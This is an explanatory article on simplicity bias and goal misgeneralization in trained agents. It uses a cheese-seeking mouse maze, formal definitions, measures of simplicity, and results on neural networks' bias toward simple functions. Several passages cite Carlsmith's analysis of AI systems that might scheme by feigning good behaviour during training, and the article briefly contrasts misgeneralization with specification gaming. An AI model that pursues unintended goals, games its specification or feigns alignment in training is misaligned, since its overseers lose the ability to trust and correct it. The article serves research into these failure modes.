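# Simplicity bias in learned policies: which goal an agent pursues when training leaves the goal open

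## What it means for a goal to be underspecified

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning method to settle on a simple solution when several solutions fit its training data equally well. Designers train an agent by rewarding it or giving it examples to copy, and often more than one goal would have produced the same rewards or examples. The training then leaves the goal underspecified, and something other than the reward determines which goal the agent pursues when the goals call for different behavior. Several writers on AI safety suspect that a form of Occam's razor applies, so the agent ends up with the simpler or easier goal. If they are right, designers could exploit this by choosing intended goals that are easy compared with the alternatives.

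### Policies, rewards and a mouse in a maze

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the learned rule that maps its observations, and any instructions it receives, to actions. This rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting those parameters.

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. It is designed to increase the return, which is the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ slightly below 1 for every step of delay, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. Imitation learning uses no reward. The designers record an expert at work and adjust the policy until its actions match the expert's.

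Suppose designers want to train a simulated mouse to find cheese. They generate thousands of mazes with different walls, drop the mouse somewhere in each, and give it a reward of 1 when it reaches the cheese, which is always in the top-right corner. After training, the mouse runs straight to the cheese in any new maze where the cheese is in that corner. This example simplifies one from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022).

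Both "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" fit everything that happened in training. Reaching the cheese is the intended goal, the one the designers want the policy to pursue. Reaching the corner is a confounding goal, which earns about the same reward in training but calls for different behaviour in some new situation. To tell which goal the policy has learned, the designers need an out-of-distribution test, which is a test in situations unlike those in training. For example, they could move the cheese to the bottom left and watch where the mouse goes. Generating more mazes of the same sort would not distinguish the two goals.

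Such a test can distinguish two goals only if they lead to different behavior in it. A mouse that runs to the empty top-right corner might have learned to seek that corner or to keep moving up and to the right, and finding out which would take another maze. In this literature, an agent "pursues" a goal if the goal explains its behavior well. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent appears to optimize some reward, and this wording does not imply that the network contains a representation of cheese or corners.

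### Misgeneralization, bad rewards and incompetence

If the mouse runs skilfully to the empty corner, it shows goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in a new situation after training that correctly rewarded the intended one. This definition excludes failures caused by incompetence or by rewarding the wrong goal.

The second half excludes badly written rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, contrasts the phenomenon with specification gaming, where the designers' specification has a flaw they did not foresee. If the designers had rewarded the mouse for touching anything yellow, and it had spent its time on yellow floor tiles, the reward would be at fault. The reward in the cheese maze has no fault. The mouse received it only when it reached the cheese, and the same would have been true with the cheese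 elsewhere.

Goal misgeneralization does not include failures of capability. If the mouse sees its maze upside down, it may run into walls, but this is a failure of capability and isn't evidence about its goal. Langosco and colleagues regard goal misgeneralization as potentially more dangerous than capability failure, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

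Their formal criterion compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes in the test. On one explanation the agent is optimizing some reward function R. On the other it is a mere "device", which follows a fixed rule d with no aim. Each explanation assigns the path a probability, averaged over all the candidates with prior weights η:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

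A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and yet p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. A mouse that takes the shortest route to an empty corner in maze after maze clearly meets this definition, but one that bumps into walls does not. Whether a policy meets it depends on the chosen priors. Langosco and colleagues calculated p_agt and p_dev in a small grid world. In their larger video-game environments, they instead hypothesized a goal to explain the behaviour they saw.

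This can also happen outside reinforcement learning. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post to the DeepMind work, points out that any learning system can acquire a goal that correlates with the intended one during training but not afterward.

### One policy, several tasks

The mouse had one task and no instructions. Many agents have several tasks and receive a specification of the one to perform each time. Their policy is task-conditioned, written π(a | s, Z), which is the probability of action a given the observed state s and an encoding Z of the task. Z may be a sentence, a demonstration, a code number or a reward.

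Giulio Starace based his account of goal misgeneralization on such policies in his University of Amsterdam master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023). He starts from the premise that goal misgeneralization always involves at least two tasks, since without a second one the agent would have nothing else to pursue. He therefore includes the second task in his definition.

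Let C be a set of tasks, each with its own reward function and its own rules for how the world responds to actions. Training draws tasks from one distribution over C and testing draws them from another. With reinforcement learning, the designers look for the policy with the highest expected return across the training tasks; with imitation, for the one whose behaviour departs least from the expert's. Let M_c measure success at task c, for instance as the share of attempts that succeed. Now take an agent that has trained successfully on the intended task c₁. It misgeneralizes if there is a confounding task c₂, also possible in the test, such that

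E[M_c₂ | instructed to do c₁] > E[M_c₁ | instructed to do c₁].

The inequality holds when the designers ask for task 1 but the agent does better at task 2. Suppose they instruct the mouse to go to the cheese in 100 test mazes, and it reaches the corner in 90 and the cheese in 15. The inequality then holds by a wide margin.

The inequality alone, however, does not rule out incompetence. A mouse that wanders at random, reaching the corner six times in a hundred and the cheese four times, also satisfies it. Starace therefore adds a condition in words that the agent must pursue c₂ capably, by which he means that it scores significantly higher on c₂ than on most other tasks in C. This helps, but almost any policy scores high on an easy task. If every corridor leads to the corner, an aimless mouse will appear to seek it. A fair test therefore also needs a baseline, such as the score on c₂ of a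 policy that ignores the instruction.

### A specification as a lossy message

Starace explains underspecification as a problem of communication. The designers have a notion N of the task in mind, but the agent receives only X, their expression of it in some language. He measures the information in each by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, the average uncertainty that learning the outcome would remove. An expression usually compresses the notion, so H(X) ≤ H(N), and one expression may fit several notions.

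He separates two sources of loss. A language may be unable to express part of the goal. Without negation, for example, nobody can ask for the absence of something. Or the speaker may choose to leave out detail, saying "go to the block" instead of listing every muscle movement.

Suppose the designers of a maze-running mouse were equally likely to have meant any of four tasks: reach the cheese, reach the top-right corner, reach the nearest yellow object, or reach the point farthest from the bottom left. Identifying the intended task takes two bits of information. If the cheese is always in the top-right corner and nothing else is yellow, all four tasks give the same rewards at the same moments, so the rewards provide neither bit. The goal is then underspecified even though the reward is correct. The reward function's code specifies cheese, but training exposes the policy only to the function's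 values in the training mazes.

The entropy inequality needs a small correction because the thesis allows many expressions for one notion, and synonyms raise the entropy of the message without narrowing down the task. A better measure of ambiguity is H(N | X), the uncertainty that remains after the message arrives, which is still two bits in the example.

Starace expects natural language to lose less of the intended goal than rewards do for the same engineering effort, because a reward is a single number, while words can be combined. This is plausible, but if the sentence "go to the cheese" only ever accompanies mazes with cheese in the corner, the policy may learn to treat "cheese" as a name for the corner. Language removes the ambiguity only if the policy gets the meaning of the words from somewhere else, such as a language model trained on ordinary text.

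Starace's thesis holds that goal misgeneralization is a direct consequence of causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes a correlated feature for the cause. In the maze, reaching the cheese causes the reward, while reaching the corner is only correlated with it. Starace suggests that goal misgeneralization arises when the confounding feature is easier to learn. This account fits the maze well but some other cases less well. Langosco and colleagues also studied an agent that must collect keys to open chests and is rewarded for the chests. The keys do help cause the reward, so an agent that keeps hoarding keys it has no use for has mistaken a means for an end, rather than a correlated feature for a cause.

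### Coinciding goals and either-or rewards

Training can leave a goal open in two ways, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the other.

With *coinciding goals*, the same behaviour achieves both goals in training, as in the cheese maze. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict version, in which a training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have exactly the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. The paper then proves a lemma about training methods that may output any agent that performs optimally in training. If a second objective diverges badly from the intended one outside training, such a method may output an agent that optimizes the second objective there. The lemma does not estimate how often this happens.

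*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser requirement: a training situation provides no signal against the confounding goal if every policy that is optimal for that goal is also optimal for the intended one. The reverse need not hold. If the cheese lies in the only corridor that leads to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner collects the cheese on its way, but a mouse heading for the cheese may never reach the corner.

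Goals can count as coinciding even if they differ in a small share of training mazes. Let α be the share in which the cheese is not in the corner, and put returns on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that always heads for the corner loses nothing in the other mazes and at most 1 in each of these, so it loses at most α on average. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a hundred, for example, the average loss is at most 0.01. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible return, say within ε of it, so training can still produce the corner-seeking policy if α ≤ ε.

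With an *either-or reward*, the two goals require different behaviour during training, and the agent is rewarded for achieving either. For example, a mouse might receive a reward of 1 for reaching either the cheese in one corner or the bell in another. The designers can see during training which one it goes to, whereas if the goals coincide, they cannot tell which goal it is pursuing until they run an out-of-distribution test.

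Distance now matters too. In the original maze, a mouse walks the same route whether it seeks the cheese or the corner, so the length of the route cannot favour either goal. But suppose the bell is 10 steps away and the cheese 40. With γ = 0.99, the bell is worth 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and the cheese 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67. A mouse that learns to go for the bell collects more return, so a simplicity bias isn't needed to explain its behaviour. An experiment of this design is evidence for such a bias only if both goals yield the same return.

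If the designers wanted only the cheese, then including the bell in the reward was a mistake, and the bell-seeking mouse has not misgeneralized under the strict definition. Its behavior would still count as misgeneralization under Starace's inequality, which compares scores in the test.

### The easier-goal argument

So far, goal misgeneralization is only a possibility. Langosco and colleagues say it requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and a confounding goal must correlate with the intended one during training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions easy to meet, since almost every real problem needs varied training and complex environments contain many confounding goals. They think the outcome then depends mostly on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the training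 data equally well. They expect the goals that agents learn by mistake to be easier to learn than the intended ones.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, offers an intuition for why a search through a network's parameter settings is more likely to find a simple goal, but reports no experiment of its own. A simple goal takes few parameters to encode and leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings implement it. With three parameters, for example, a goal that fixes one leaves a surface of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line. A footnote acknowledges that parameters encode policies, not goals, so the argument relies on the expectation that simple goals generally allow simple policies. One commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more.

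Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Several goals fit the training: the data, the reward and any instructions do not single out the intended one.
2. Among the functions that fit its training, a learning method favours simple ones.
3. Simple functions correspond to simple or easy goals.
4. So the policy pursues the easier of the goals that fit.
5. So designers should make the intended goal easier than the confounding ones.

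Experimenters can guarantee premise 1 by building the right maze. Premises 2 and 3 can fail independently. A network might strongly favour simple functions and still show no preference for simple goals, because most of what a maze-running policy computes is how to get past the walls, and that part is the same for the cheese and the corner. Step 5 also requires the designers to know in advance which goal will be easier for the network to learn, and that may not be the goal that is easier to describe in English.

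## Different meanings of "simple" and "easy"

Writers who call one goal simpler than another may mean that it is easier to describe, easier to learn, or something else. A goal can be easy to describe but hard to learn, or the reverse. Even for features, the properties of an input that a network can use, such as the colour of an object, Paren (2026) finds "no consensus" in *Sometimes less is more* on what makes one simple. The competing measures he lists include the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes, the size of the smallest network that can learn the feature, and how well a linear readout recovers it before training. The easier-goal argument conflates at least five notions of simplicity or ease, each of which an experimenter can measure or estimate before running an out-of-distribution test.

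### Five things to measure

The *description length of a goal* is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that decides whether a situation achieves the goal. It is a case of Kolmogorov complexity (K). No procedure computes K exactly for every object, so in practice an experimenter writes the shortest programs she can find for "at the cheese" and "at the top-right corner" and counts the bits in each. Each count is an upper bound on that goal's description length.

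The *description length of a policy* is the length of the shortest program that picks the same actions in every situation. For the mouse, most of that program deals with walls. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, an essay on AI systems that might feign good behaviour during training, distinguishes two measures of simplicity. Re-writing simplicity is the amount of code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Parameter simplicity is the number of parameters the network uses to run that algorithm. Carlsmith mostly works with parameters, because this avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language and because only a limited number of parameters are available during training. One way to estimate parameter simplicity in advance is to train smaller and smaller networks on each goal alone and note the smallest that succeeds.

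*Ease of learning* is how little training a policy needs before it reliably achieves a goal. To measure this, an experimenter trains one group of untrained agents in mazes where only reaching the cheese gives reward, and another in mazes where only reaching the corner does, with the cheese placed at random in both. She then counts how many attempts each group needs before it succeeds in, say, 95 of 100 mazes.

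*Ease of execution* is how few steps and how little skill or computation the goal takes once the agent has learned it. Two measures of it are the length of the shortest route and the success rate of an agent that moves at random. In the original maze, the cheese and the corner score the same on both.

*Availability* is how readily the network extracts from its input the feature that a goal depends on. A cheese-seeking mouse must find a small yellow shape anywhere in the picture, while a corner-seeking one can ignore the shape altogether. One way of measuring this is online coding, which *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) applies to language models. Imagine a sender who knows a list of labels ("cheese on the left", "cheese on the right") and a receiver who knows only the pictures. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block,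 both train the same small classifier on the network's internal activity, using the labels sent so far, and use its predictions to compress the next block. The whole message takes

L = n₁ log₂ C − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

bits, where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, C the number of possible labels, and pᵢ the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct labels after i blocks. Without compression, 1,000 two-way labels take 1,000 bits. If the classifier catches on early, the message might take 200, and the feature is then easy to extract.

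*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports this measure of extraction difficulty for pairs of text features in GPT-2, a small language model. Across ten set-ups, the ratio of the unintended feature's difficulty to the intended feature's ranged from 0.19 to 5.64, so neither kind was always easier to extract.

This quantity is also called "minimum description length", although it counts the bits needed to send labels to a particular learner, not the length of a program for a goal. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) points out that, with small blocks, it also captures how quickly the learner finds a regularity. That is closer to ease of learning, so the quantity isn't a pure measure of availability.

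### Cases that separate them

Suppose the mouse's goal is to visit every square of a large maze exactly once. A line or two of code can check whether it has succeeded, but if the maze has many loops, nobody knows a method that always finds such a route quickly. The policy's description length doesn't reflect this difficulty, because it ignores running time. A program that tries every route until one works is also short, even though it would take far too long to run. A typical policy network, however, performs a fixed amount of computation for each action.

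Other short rules are easy to carry out but hard to discover. Paren trained networks on parity problems, in which the input is a string of bits and the label depends on whether a secret subset of them contains an odd or an even number of ones. With 18 bits and a secret subset of nine, there are 48,620 possible subsets, so identifying the right one takes fewer than 16 bits. After training on 2,400 examples, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, classified 99.3% of them correctly but only 53.7% of new ones, where guessing gives 50%. It had largely memorized the examples, even though storing 2,400 labels takes about 2,400 bits, some 150 times as many as identifying the subset.

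The transformer solved the same problem perfectly when Paren gave it 80,000 examples and ten times as many training steps. With 80,000 examples and the original number of steps, it did no better than chance, while a multilayer perceptron, an older and plainer design, reliably learned parities of up to 22 bits. The two networks also differed in size and learning rate, so Paren does not present this as a direct comparison. Still, calling the rule easy or hard to learn requires specifying the network, the amount of data and the length of training.

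A long list of habits, by contrast, can be quick to learn. Suppose an agent faces 500 rooms with four doors each, and one door in every room, chosen at random, gives an immediate reward. The complete policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, two for each room, and no shorter program will do. Yet an agent that tries the doors one after another needs on average two and a half tries per room, or about 1,250 in all. A single lock that opens on a 20-digit code, and gives no reward until every digit is right, is far harder to learn even though its policy is simpler to describe. That policy takes only about 66 bits and the agent could execute it in 20 key presses, but with 10²⁰ codes to try, it has practically no chance of finding the right one by trial and error.

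An object can also be near and hard to recognize. If the cheese is three steps away but the same colour as the floor, and a bright bell is thirty steps away, the cheese is easier to reach but the bell is easier to recognize, or more "available". Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied availability on its own in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated artificial data with a "core" feature that predicted the correct label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that was never more reliable than that. They then made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal in the input. With enough amplification, nonlinear networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even when the shortcut was less reliable. In another test, the features were the colours of a circle and a square, and an image classifier tended to rely on the larger shape. These networks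 only classified inputs and didn't move towards anything, so the experiments don't show how much extra visibility would make up for a given distance.

Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why an agent may find an unintended goal easier to learn: the goal may use simpler features, or it may be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. Only the first reason concerns simplicity. "Collect keys" is no shorter than "open chests", and both require the agent to recognize one kind of object. Langosco and colleagues suggest that their agent may have learned to hoard keys because collecting keys is denser than opening chests. If so, the result is evidence about the effect of reward frequency and does not support Occam's razor.

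Paren expects measures of simplicity to agree closely except on carefully constructed functions, since each reflects how much information it takes to describe a function. That may well be true for the features of natural images, though he doesn't measure it. It is less convincing for goals, because moving the bell twenty steps further away makes it harder to reach without changing what a bell is.

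### Simple in which language?

Description length depends on the programming language. Let K_A(g) be the description length of goal g in language A. Since a programmer can write an interpreter for any general-purpose language in any other, two languages never disagree by more than a constant:

|K_A(g) − K_B(g)| ≤ c for every g.

The constant c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, one for each direction. It hardly matters for long objects. If c is 500 bits, no change of language will make the description of an encyclopedia shorter than that of a postcard. For short goals, however, the choice of language can reverse the ranking. The corner might take 10 bits and the cheese 60 in a language built for coordinates, and the reverse in a language with built-in names for food. Both sets of lengths are consistent with the bound, which guarantees that two languages rank a pair of goals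 alike only if the lengths differ by more than 2c, here 1,000 bits. Two goals of at most 60 bits can't differ by that much.

Carlsmith observes that writers often dismiss the constant, and says he does not know when it matters to an argument about goals. It clearly can matter when comparing two goals that each take a few dozen bits to describe.

The easier-goal argument presumably depends on simplicity in the network's own language, which is determined by what its architecture and earlier training make easy to express. For a large model that already has a rich picture of the world, Carlsmith therefore counts only the extra parameters needed to turn an existing concept into a goal. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may take more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, it is not obvious that pursuing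 one takes more parameters than pursuing the other.

Carlsmith backs this up with a rough calculation. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, a 50-bit label is enough to single out any of them. At one parameter per bit, specifying a typical concept takes 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith warns that the details would be tricky to work out, and treating a goal as a label in a list of concepts is only a toy model. Still, the calculation suggests that differences in description length between goals might be tiny in a large pretrained model. By contrast, a maze agent that starts from random parameters has to build a cheese detector out of pixels before it can pursue cheese.

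### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a goal

Premise 3 of the easier-goal argument moves from simple functions to simple goals. That move would be safe if there were only one sensible way to split a policy into a goal and a method of pursuing it. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that there is more than one. They imagined an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer what the person values.

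They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, with all the person's errors and biases included. The pair fits the observed policy π if

p(R) = π.

Every reward function fits the evidence, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. If the observer then tries to act on the person's behalf, then for any policy the observer chooses, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

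The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Mindermann and Armstrong answer with three degenerate pairs, which fit perfectly and miss the point. Take a mouse that always runs to the top-right corner:

- The mouse wants nothing. Its reward is zero everywhere, and its planner simply produces the moves it makes.
- The mouse wants to make exactly the moves it makes. Each gives a reward of 1, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
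- The mouse hates every move it makes, and its planner picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

In a talk about this result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be of the form "humans are fully rational". For the mouse, this corresponds to the pair in which it wants to do exactly what it does.

All three pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair that fits. Applying the shortest pair's planner to its reward yields π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three. Each is therefore longer than the shortest pair by at most those few lines, provided that the language can express such basic operations briefly. Negating both parts of the true pair (p, R) also adds little length. If the negated planner is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R), with the opposite values and only two extra minus signs.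 For example, a mouse that wants to reach the corner and plans well behaves exactly like a mouse that wants to avoid the corner and chooses the worst actions for doing so.

To prove that Occam's razor picks a wrong pair, one would also have to show that the true pair is noticeably longer than the shortest. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is, and give informal arguments. Human biases are intricate. In anchoring, for instance, an irrelevant number such as the end of one's social security number changes the price one will pay, and a true description would have to specify the size of that change for chocolate, wine and everything else. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple recipe for separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

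A critic on a web forum accepted the constructions, and even suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient, but found the arguments for the conjecture weak. The critic argued that the length of the true pair matters only relative to the shortest program that generates the same policy, and that program may be the true pair itself. Suppose a person's behaviour comes from a planner acting on a reward, the two together take 10,000 bits, and no shorter program produces the behaviour. Each degenerate pair has to contain the policy, so it takes 10,000 bits plus a few lines, which makes it longer than the true pair. The critic added that the original argument would prove too much. One can also "explain" the history of the universe with an initial state that lists every event and laws that do nothing, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

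*Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates Armstrong's case that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, even the complete policy. In a companion piece, *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) imagines someone bidding for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to you. If she bids 5 euros, we can't tell from the bid whether she values the bar at 5 euros, or values it at 3 and habitually bids 2 too much.

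The critic answered that every program for the policy, including the shortest, settles some things that the policy leaves open, so extra information need not make a program longer. This seems right, but a program that outputs both the policy and a catalogue of biases may be no longer than one for the policy alone only if a short computation can extract the catalogue from the policy. Nobody has found such a computation or shown that none exists, so the conjecture remains open. Even if it is false, the true pair is shorter than its negation by only two minus signs, and a different choice of language could reverse that difference.

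For trained agents, one direction of the link between goals and policies is sound:

K(π) ≤ K(p) + K(R) + c.

A short planner and a short goal make a short policy if running time is ignored, but the converse is false. "Keep moving up and to the right" is a short policy compatible with wanting to reach the corner, wanting to touch the top wall, or wanting nothing. So proof that training favours simple policies would not show that it favours simple goals. Langosco and colleagues, whose criterion needs a prior over reward functions, concede that a useful one is generally hard to define. Mindermann and Armstrong call for "normative assumptions", prior beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational.

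However, a mouse that seeks the corner and one that hates the corner but acts against its own preferences take the same route in every maze, so a designer who cares only about behaviour need not choose between them. A mouse that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner take different routes when the cheese moves, and an experiment can tell them apart without finding the one true split between goal and planning.

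### A claim that could turn out false

If "easier" means only "the one the agent chose", then the agent always chooses the easier goal, and no experiment could show otherwise. Carlsmith uses the term "trivial simplicity" for the similar mistake of treating "simpler" as another word for "more probable beforehand". Occam's razor is the claim that hypotheses that are simple by some *independent* standard are more probable, and without that standard it is a tautology.

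It is easy to label a feature by how much a model relies on it and then use that label to explain the reliance. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) calls one feature a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies on it more, as shown by examples where the two conflict. This definition describes the outcome well but can't explain it. Hermann and colleagues come close to the same problem when they introduce availability as whatever makes a model use a feature more than its statistical value warrants. Their experiments avoid circularity because they set the amplification of each feature while generating the data, before any network had trained on it.

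*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) offers a standard for availability that does not require the experimenter to build the data. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. A feature is available if its labels align with the main patterns in that table, which implies that the network learns it fast. Researchers can calculate this alignment without any out-of-distribution examples.

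*Minimum description length* can be used in the same way. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) reports that it accurately predicts how learners behave out of distribution on partly synthetic datasets, and that the preferred feature changes with the amount of training data. To see how this can happen, suppose one rule takes 10 bits to state and is wrong for a tenth of the examples, so correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per example. Another rule takes 100 bits and is never wrong. The short rule plus its corrections takes fewer bits for up to about 190 examples, and the long rule takes fewer after that. If two goals coincide perfectly in training, neither makes errors that the other avoids, so more data of the same kind will not change which one has the shorter total description.

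In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem. The claim that colour is easier than shape can help explain this choice only if a measurement made without reference to the choice also shows that colour is easier.

The experimenter also has to name the measure before the test. Someone who calculates all five and then cites whichever matches the agent's choice will nearly always find a match. If the five measures were independent and each had a one-half chance of matching, at least one would match 31 times out of 32.

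## Why trained neural networks favour simple functions

The best evidence for premise 2 of the easier-goal argument, that learning methods favour simple functions among those that fit, comes from supervised learning. There, a network receives inputs with the correct labels, such as pictures marked "cheese" or "bell", and its answers don't affect what it sees next. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small batch of examples and uses the gradient to find the direction of change in the parameters that reduces the error on those examples fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in that direction.

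Researchers have two main explanations for why training tends to produce simple functions. One is that simple functions take up more of parameter space, so training is more likely to find them. The other is that networks learn simple features first and then receive little pressure to learn anything else.

### Simple functions take up more of parameter space

A network whose parameters are 30 on-off switches illustrates the 2022 forum post's intuition about free parameters. A function that needs 10 switches in particular positions leaves the other 20 free, so 2²⁰ settings, about a million, produce it. A function that needs 20 switches in particular positions has only 2¹⁰ settings, or 1,024. Setting all the switches at random is therefore 1,024 times as likely to produce the first function as the second.

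Something similar holds for real networks, according to Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They write P(f) for the probability that a network with random parameters computes the function f, and apply a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is a computable approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network's design but not on f. If a = 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the upper limit on a function's probability. The bound applies only if the map from parameters to functions is simple to describe and many parameter settings produce the same function. It doesn't prove that a network is biased, but it describes the form any bias would take.

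Valle Pérez and his co-authors measured whether random parameter settings favour simple functions, using a small network with seven inputs and one output, each 0 or 1. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed a curve on which the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have appeared twice. All of the high-probability functions had low complexity, measured by how well a standard compression method shortens the list of their 128 outputs. They estimate that the probabilities of different functions vary over 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated from the curve, since ten billion draws are too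 few to reveal a function with a probability of 10⁻³⁰.

A bias toward simple functions also has to offset the larger number of complex ones. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so a network that chose among them evenly would nearly always produce a complex one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found that in ordinary networks the two effects roughly cancel. Each function of complexity K has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, so the total probability of all functions of that complexity is about the same for every K. A slightly weaker bias would not be enough. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 100 would together be 2⁸, or 256, times as likely as those of complexity 20.

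To check that this bias is what makes networks generalize, Mingard and co-workers varied its strength. They used networks with the tanh activation function, an S-shaped nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input, because increasing the spread of the random initial parameters in these networks weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained networks with spreads of 1 and 8 on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly. When the correct function was simple, the network with the stronger bias (a spread of 1) made far fewer errors on the test half, and the function it found most often was usually simpler than the correct one. The network with the weaker bias typically settled on functions more complex than the correct one. When the correct function was very complex,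 both networks did badly.

The network with a spread of 8 still strongly favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this bias was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. The same pattern appeared with handwritten digits and small photographs, where a larger initial spread and more layers each led to more errors. Those networks were too large for the full calculation, so the explanation is extended to them by analogy with the small case.

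These results concern randomly drawn parameters, but networks are usually trained with SGD. The volume explanation therefore works only if SGD finds the functions that fit the data about as often as random draws would. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed this. Mingard and colleagues checked it in the seven-input system by multiplying the measured probabilities for random parameters by an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions found in 1,000 training runs. Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD may add its own biases, and they expect such biases to matter in large systems such as GPT-4.

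### What a ten-bit difference is worth

If the prior probability of a function halves with each extra bit of length, a small difference in length has a large effect. Suppose two goals fit the training data equally well, and the policy that heads for the corner is 10 bits shorter than the one that heads for the cheese. The prior odds are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the corner. Training on more mazes with the cheese in the corner would not change these odds.

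Now suppose the designers are training the mouse to copy an expert and include some mazes with a fork where both branches lead to the corner, but only the left one passes the cheese. The expert turns left. The cheese policy predicted this with certainty and the corner policy with a probability of one half, so the episode doubles the odds for the cheese. After n such episodes the odds for the corner are

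2^(10 − n) to 1.

Ten episodes bring the odds to even, and fifteen make the cheese 32 times as likely as the corner. If only one training maze in a hundred has such a fork, the designers need about 1,000 mazes to reach even odds. A fork where the expert must turn away from the corner to get the cheese is much more informative. If each policy makes the wrong turn 1% of the time, a single episode multiplies the odds for the cheese by 99, so two are more than enough to overcome the 10 bits.

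The calculation depends on several simplifications. It sets the constant a in the bound to 1. With a = 0.5, the same 10 bits would give odds of only 32 to 1, and five forks would cancel them. It also measures length in the network's own language, not in English. Finally, it compares one corner policy with one cheese policy, although many policies could pursue either goal. If there were 1,024 equally long cheese policies and only one corner policy, the two goals would start out equally likely.

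The formula's largest omission is the path that training takes. It models training as a draw from all the policies that fit, so what the network learned along the way makes no difference. Carlsmith, discussing whether simplicity favours AI systems that scheme, points out a strange consequence of ignoring the path. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest goal that could lead a system to behave well in training, a system trained only on collecting gold coins might end up with that goal. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path.

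Still, a calculation like this can predict what real networks do. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* tests one on networks that judge whether a handwritten digit is smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determines the label, but its colour also correlates with the label. For each feature, the experimenters added the estimated bits needed to describe a network that uses it to the bits needed to correct that network's errors. They then calculated how much data it would take for shape to have a lower total than colour. When they trained networks on datasets of different sizes, the predicted and observed points at which the networks switched from colour to shape had a correlation of 0.976 across all set-ups. The switch was gradual, however, and networks trained on intermediate amounts of data used both features.

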